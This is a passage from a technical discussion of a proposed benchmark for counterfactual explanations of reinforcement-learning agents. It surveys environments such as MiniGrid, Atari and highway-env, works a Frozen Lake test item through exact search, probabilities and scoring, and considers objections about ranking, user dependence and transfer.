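MiniGrid offers grid tasks with walls, keys and goals. The agent's input includes a written mission, so a researcher could change the goal without changing the grid, which makes MiniGrid a good starting point for questions such as "what if the agent had been looking for the other key?" Moves are deterministic by default, so designers would have to add randomness. They would also have to specify a version. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*, version 3.1.0 of May 2026 repaired a task called MultiRoom-N4-S5,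 so results from before and after that release may not be comparable despite the task's unchanged name.

For competing objectives, the Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium* keeps the reward for each objective separate, and a program can then combine them using chosen weights, such as 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 in its example. This would allow exact answers to questions about preferences. Suppose option A brings rewards of (5, 0, −2) and option B brings (2, 6, −1). With the example's weights, A scores 3.6 and B scores 2.6. If a weight of t moves from the first objective to the second, A scores 3.6 − 5t and B scores 2.6 + 4t. An agent that follows the weights therefore switches to B once t exceeds about 0.11, the smallest such shift that changes its decision. An ordinary agent is trained with one fixed set of weights, so the benchmark would need agents that accept the weights as an input.

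The driving simulator highway-env already has competing objectives and some randomness. Besides the three studies compared earlier, Rachum and colleagues cite two more that used it, one on summaries of an agent's behaviour and one on repairing agents. To serve as a benchmark, it still needs an agreed way of describing the road to the agent.

The Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the Atari games, includes more randomness than most explanation studies have used. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describe a default setting that ignores the agent's choice 25% of the time and repeats its previous action. If a path requires three different actions in three consecutive frames, the chance that the game carries out all three is 0.75³, or 42%. The documentation recommends that researchers keep this default and report it. It also recommends reporting whether they limited the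 agent to a game's minimal set of actions, which determines what users can ask about.

A program can also save an Atari game and return to that moment later. A forum post, *how to restore previous state to gym environment*, gives the commands for an older version of the software. A method could use these commands to try several actions from the same moment. They would not help with a generated picture, such as one of Pacman in a new position, because the program can only return to a state it has saved.

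All five packages supply environments. A benchmark would have to add the agents, the queries and the correct answers.

### A test item on Frozen Lake

Frozen Lake is small enough for a program to work out the correct answer exactly. The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* describes a version in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice from the top left to the bottom right. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode ends at the goal, in a hole or after 100 moves. By default, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 1/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/3. If it moves against the edge of the map, it stays where it is.

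The squares have numbers from 0 to 15, row by row. Suppose the published agent always follows this policy:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start): LEFT | 1: UP | 2: UP | 3: UP |
| 4: LEFT | 5: hole | 6: LEFT | 7: hole |
| 8: UP | 9: DOWN | 10: LEFT | 11: hole |
| 12: hole | 13: RIGHT | 14: DOWN | 15: goal |

The policy looks odd but works well. In square 4, the agent presses LEFT against the edge because it can then slip only up or down, not right into the hole. Without a limit on moves, it would reach the goal in 14 of 17 attempts (82%) on average.

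A user sees the agent choose LEFT at the start and asks, "Why not DOWN?" A program then searches outwards from the start for the nearest state where the agent chooses DOWN. It checks the agent's action in each square that can be reached in one move, then in those that take two moves, and so on. It does not search beyond the holes, because the episode ends there.

| Fewest moves from the start | New squares | Agent's action |
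|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | UP, LEFT |
| 2 | 2, 8 | UP, UP |
| 3 | 3, 6, **9** | UP, LEFT, **DOWN** |

The nearest counterfactual is square 9, three moves away. The agent chooses DOWN there because the hole is above that square and the agent can't slip backwards. If the agent never chose DOWN, the search would check all 11 safe squares and prove that the query has no answer.

### The chance of getting there

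The only three-move route goes through squares 4 and 8. Each step has a probability of 1/3, so the chance of arriving in exactly three moves is 1/27, or 3.7%.

Two plans have this same chance. One is DOWN, DOWN, RIGHT, which points along the route. The other is LEFT, LEFT, UP, which the agent would choose on these squares but which works only if the agent slips sideways every time. Calculated from the agent's real action probabilities, policy fidelity is 0 (the best possible score) for LEFT, LEFT, UP and 1 for DOWN, DOWN, RIGHT.

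RACCER's stochastic uncertainty would be 26/27, or 0.96, for either plan. If each estimate used only ten test runs, as in the RACCER paper, more than two-thirds of estimates would include no successes and give an uncertainty of 1. The exact calculation avoids this error.

These figures assume that the agent carries out three fixed actions regardless of where it slips. In reality it looks at its new square and chooses again. Let E₀, E₄ and E₈ be the average number of moves it needs to reach square 9 from squares 0, 4 and 8. Then

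E₀ = 1 + ⅔E₀ + ⅓E₄,
E₄ = 1 + ⅓E₀ + ⅓E₄ + ⅓E₈,
E₈ = 1 + ⅓E₄ + ⅓E₈.

The solution is E₀ = 18, E₄ = 15 and E₈ = 9. The agent cannot fall into a hole from these squares, so it will eventually reach square 9, and it does so within 20 moves 69% of the time. A counterfactual that looks almost unreachable with a fixed plan is therefore a normal part of this agent's route. The benchmark should report both figures, or at least identify which one it uses.

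### Scoring an answer against the exact solution

Suppose four methods give different answers to the query. The program first checks whether each answer is valid, then counts how many more moves it takes than the exact solution. In the last two columns, the agent follows its own policy, with no limit on moves in the final column.

| Response | Valid | Fewest moves | Extra moves | Chance of arriving in the fewest moves | Chance of ever arriving |
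|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 9 | Yes | 3 | **0** | **3.7%** | **100%** |
| Square 14 | Yes | 5 | 2 | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| Square 4 | No | 1 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Nothing | Failure, because an answer exists | – | – | – | – |

Measures based on features could not do this, because the agent's only input is the number of its square, so every counterfactual changes that one feature. The size of the change is no more useful. Square 3 has a number closer to the start's than square 4 does, but it is three moves away and square 4 is only one.

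The item also shows why the instructions must specify which paths count. If any legal action is allowed, the nearest answer to "Why not UP?" is square 1, one move away. If only the agent's own actions count, the nearest answer is square 8, two moves away, because the agent cannot get from the start to square 1 by pressing LEFT. For DOWN, both rules happen to give square 9.

The rules of the environment matter just as much. Gajcin and Dusparic's RACCER paper describes a Frozen Lake in which an agent on ice either moves as intended or stays where it is. Under that rule, this agent would press LEFT at the start forever. Gymnasium's version lets researchers set the chance of moving as intended. Raising it from 1/3 to 0.8 would make the plan DOWN, DOWN, RIGHT succeed 51% of the time and LEFT, LEFT, UP 0.1%. Two papers could therefore both accurately report results on "Frozen Lake" even though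 their environments behave very differently.

This item can test only counterfactuals about the agent's position. The agent's input does not include the holes, so removing one would not change its action. To test counterfactuals about the map, the benchmark would need an agent that receives the whole map as input.

### When an exact search is impossible

The program had to check only 11 squares here, and the dragon grid would also be small enough to check, but an Atari game is far too large. The Farama Foundation documents an option that returns the console's 128 bytes of memory as the state. Those bytes can hold about 10³⁰⁸ different combinations, though a game uses only a small part of them. Searching outwards from a single state also soon becomes impractical, because with 18 actions there are about 1.9 million sequences of five actions and 3.6 trillion of ten.

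Gajcin and Dusparic expected this problem and wrote that researchers would have to estimate distances in large environments, but they did not say how. One option is to replace the exact distance with a range. If a complete search to a depth of four moves finds no answer, the nearest one must be at least five moves away. If a method then finds an answer nine moves away, the true distance is between five and nine. The benchmark can score later methods against the best known answer and update it when someone finds a better one, although older scores would then have to change.

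Some states can be proved unreachable from the rules alone, without a search, as with the chess pawn that would have to move backwards. A benchmark should therefore label each state as reachable, provably unreachable or unknown. The comparison of RACCER with GANterfactual-RL gave provably unreachable and unknown states the same score.

The chance that a path fails is easier to estimate than distance, because a computer can run the path repeatedly. If the true failure rate is 20%, ten runs give a standard error of 13 percentage points and 1,000 runs give about 1.3. Researchers could also train a network to predict distances and test it on small tasks where the exact distance is available. Poor results on those tasks would be a reason not to use the network, though good results would not guarantee that it is accurate in a larger game.

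### Are the explanations too different to rank?

A shared benchmark does not have to produce a single ranking of methods, which would not be meaningful if different methods help with different faults, as Rachum and colleagues predict. CEL reports each measure separately, and a benchmark could also have separate tracks for methods that answer different questions.

The drawback is that some tracks would be nearly empty. Of the methods discussed so far, several return a counterfactual state, but only ACTER and the method for continuous actions return a changed sequence of actions in the required sense. Only COUNTERPOL returns a changed policy, and a ranking with one entry is useless. It would make sense to begin with the state track and add the others when more methods exist. The objection is a good reason not to publish an overall winner, but it does not affect the case for shared agents and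 queries.

### Does quality depend on the user?

Gajcin and Dusparic's survey called for a benchmark but also gives a reason to doubt one. They write that the perceived quality of an explanation depends on the user, and that some people may find a goal harder to change than others do. Rachum and colleagues add that developers want to know why an agent fails, users want to know whether to trust it, and regulators want someone to be accountable.

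Some facts about an explanation don't depend on the user, though. In the Frozen Lake example, the agent does not choose DOWN in square 4, whatever the user prefers, and square 14 is two moves further away than square 9. A benchmark can be used to check such facts, but not to decide whether a user would rather have a nearby state or one that isolates a single cause, so its results should be reported with the purpose they apply to. The same is true of the test on people. If participants have to predict the next action, a high score is evidence that the explanations help people predict, but not that they help a regulator.

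### Will researchers tune their methods to the test?

Once a benchmark matters, researchers have a reason to tune their methods to raise their scores, even if the explanations don't improve. If the queries are fixed and public, a method could store the answers. The usual defence is to keep part of the test secret. Rachum and colleagues plan to hold back new combinations of faults.

Reinforcement learning has the advantage that new tests are easy to create. Gymnasium can generate random Frozen Lake maps that always have a path to the goal, and a program can train an agent on each map and compute the answers. An eight-by-eight grid allows 2⁶² arrangements of holes, before excluding maps with no path, which is too many to memorise. The organisers could publish a new set every year.

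Researchers can still optimise for the measures themselves, even on new maps. On small tasks, anyone could get a perfect score by submitting the search that produces the correct answers. The exact items are therefore better for finding faulty methods than for choosing among good ones, since a method that passes on 11 squares may still be too slow for anything larger. To tell good methods apart, the benchmark needs larger tasks and tests on people, which are harder to exploit with a shortcut.

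### Do results on toy tasks transfer?

There is little evidence on whether results from small tasks hold in larger ones, and it is mixed. RACCER's lead over GANterfactual-RL in sparsity carried over from small grids to the bike-sharing simulation, but its small lead in proximity did not. The queries and the version of GANterfactual-RL also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to task size alone.

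A benchmark could test whether results transfer across task sizes by running the same methods on small, medium and large versions of a task and comparing the rankings. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so an identical ranking on two tasks would be fairly unlikely by chance.

It is also unclear whether results on artificial faults carry over to real ones. Rachum and colleagues suggest collecting real faults from incident reports and software projects' public bug trackers, but warn that these faults are often specific to one project and hard to isolate. Until someone has done this work, good results on small grids justify trying a method on a real system, but not relying on it there.
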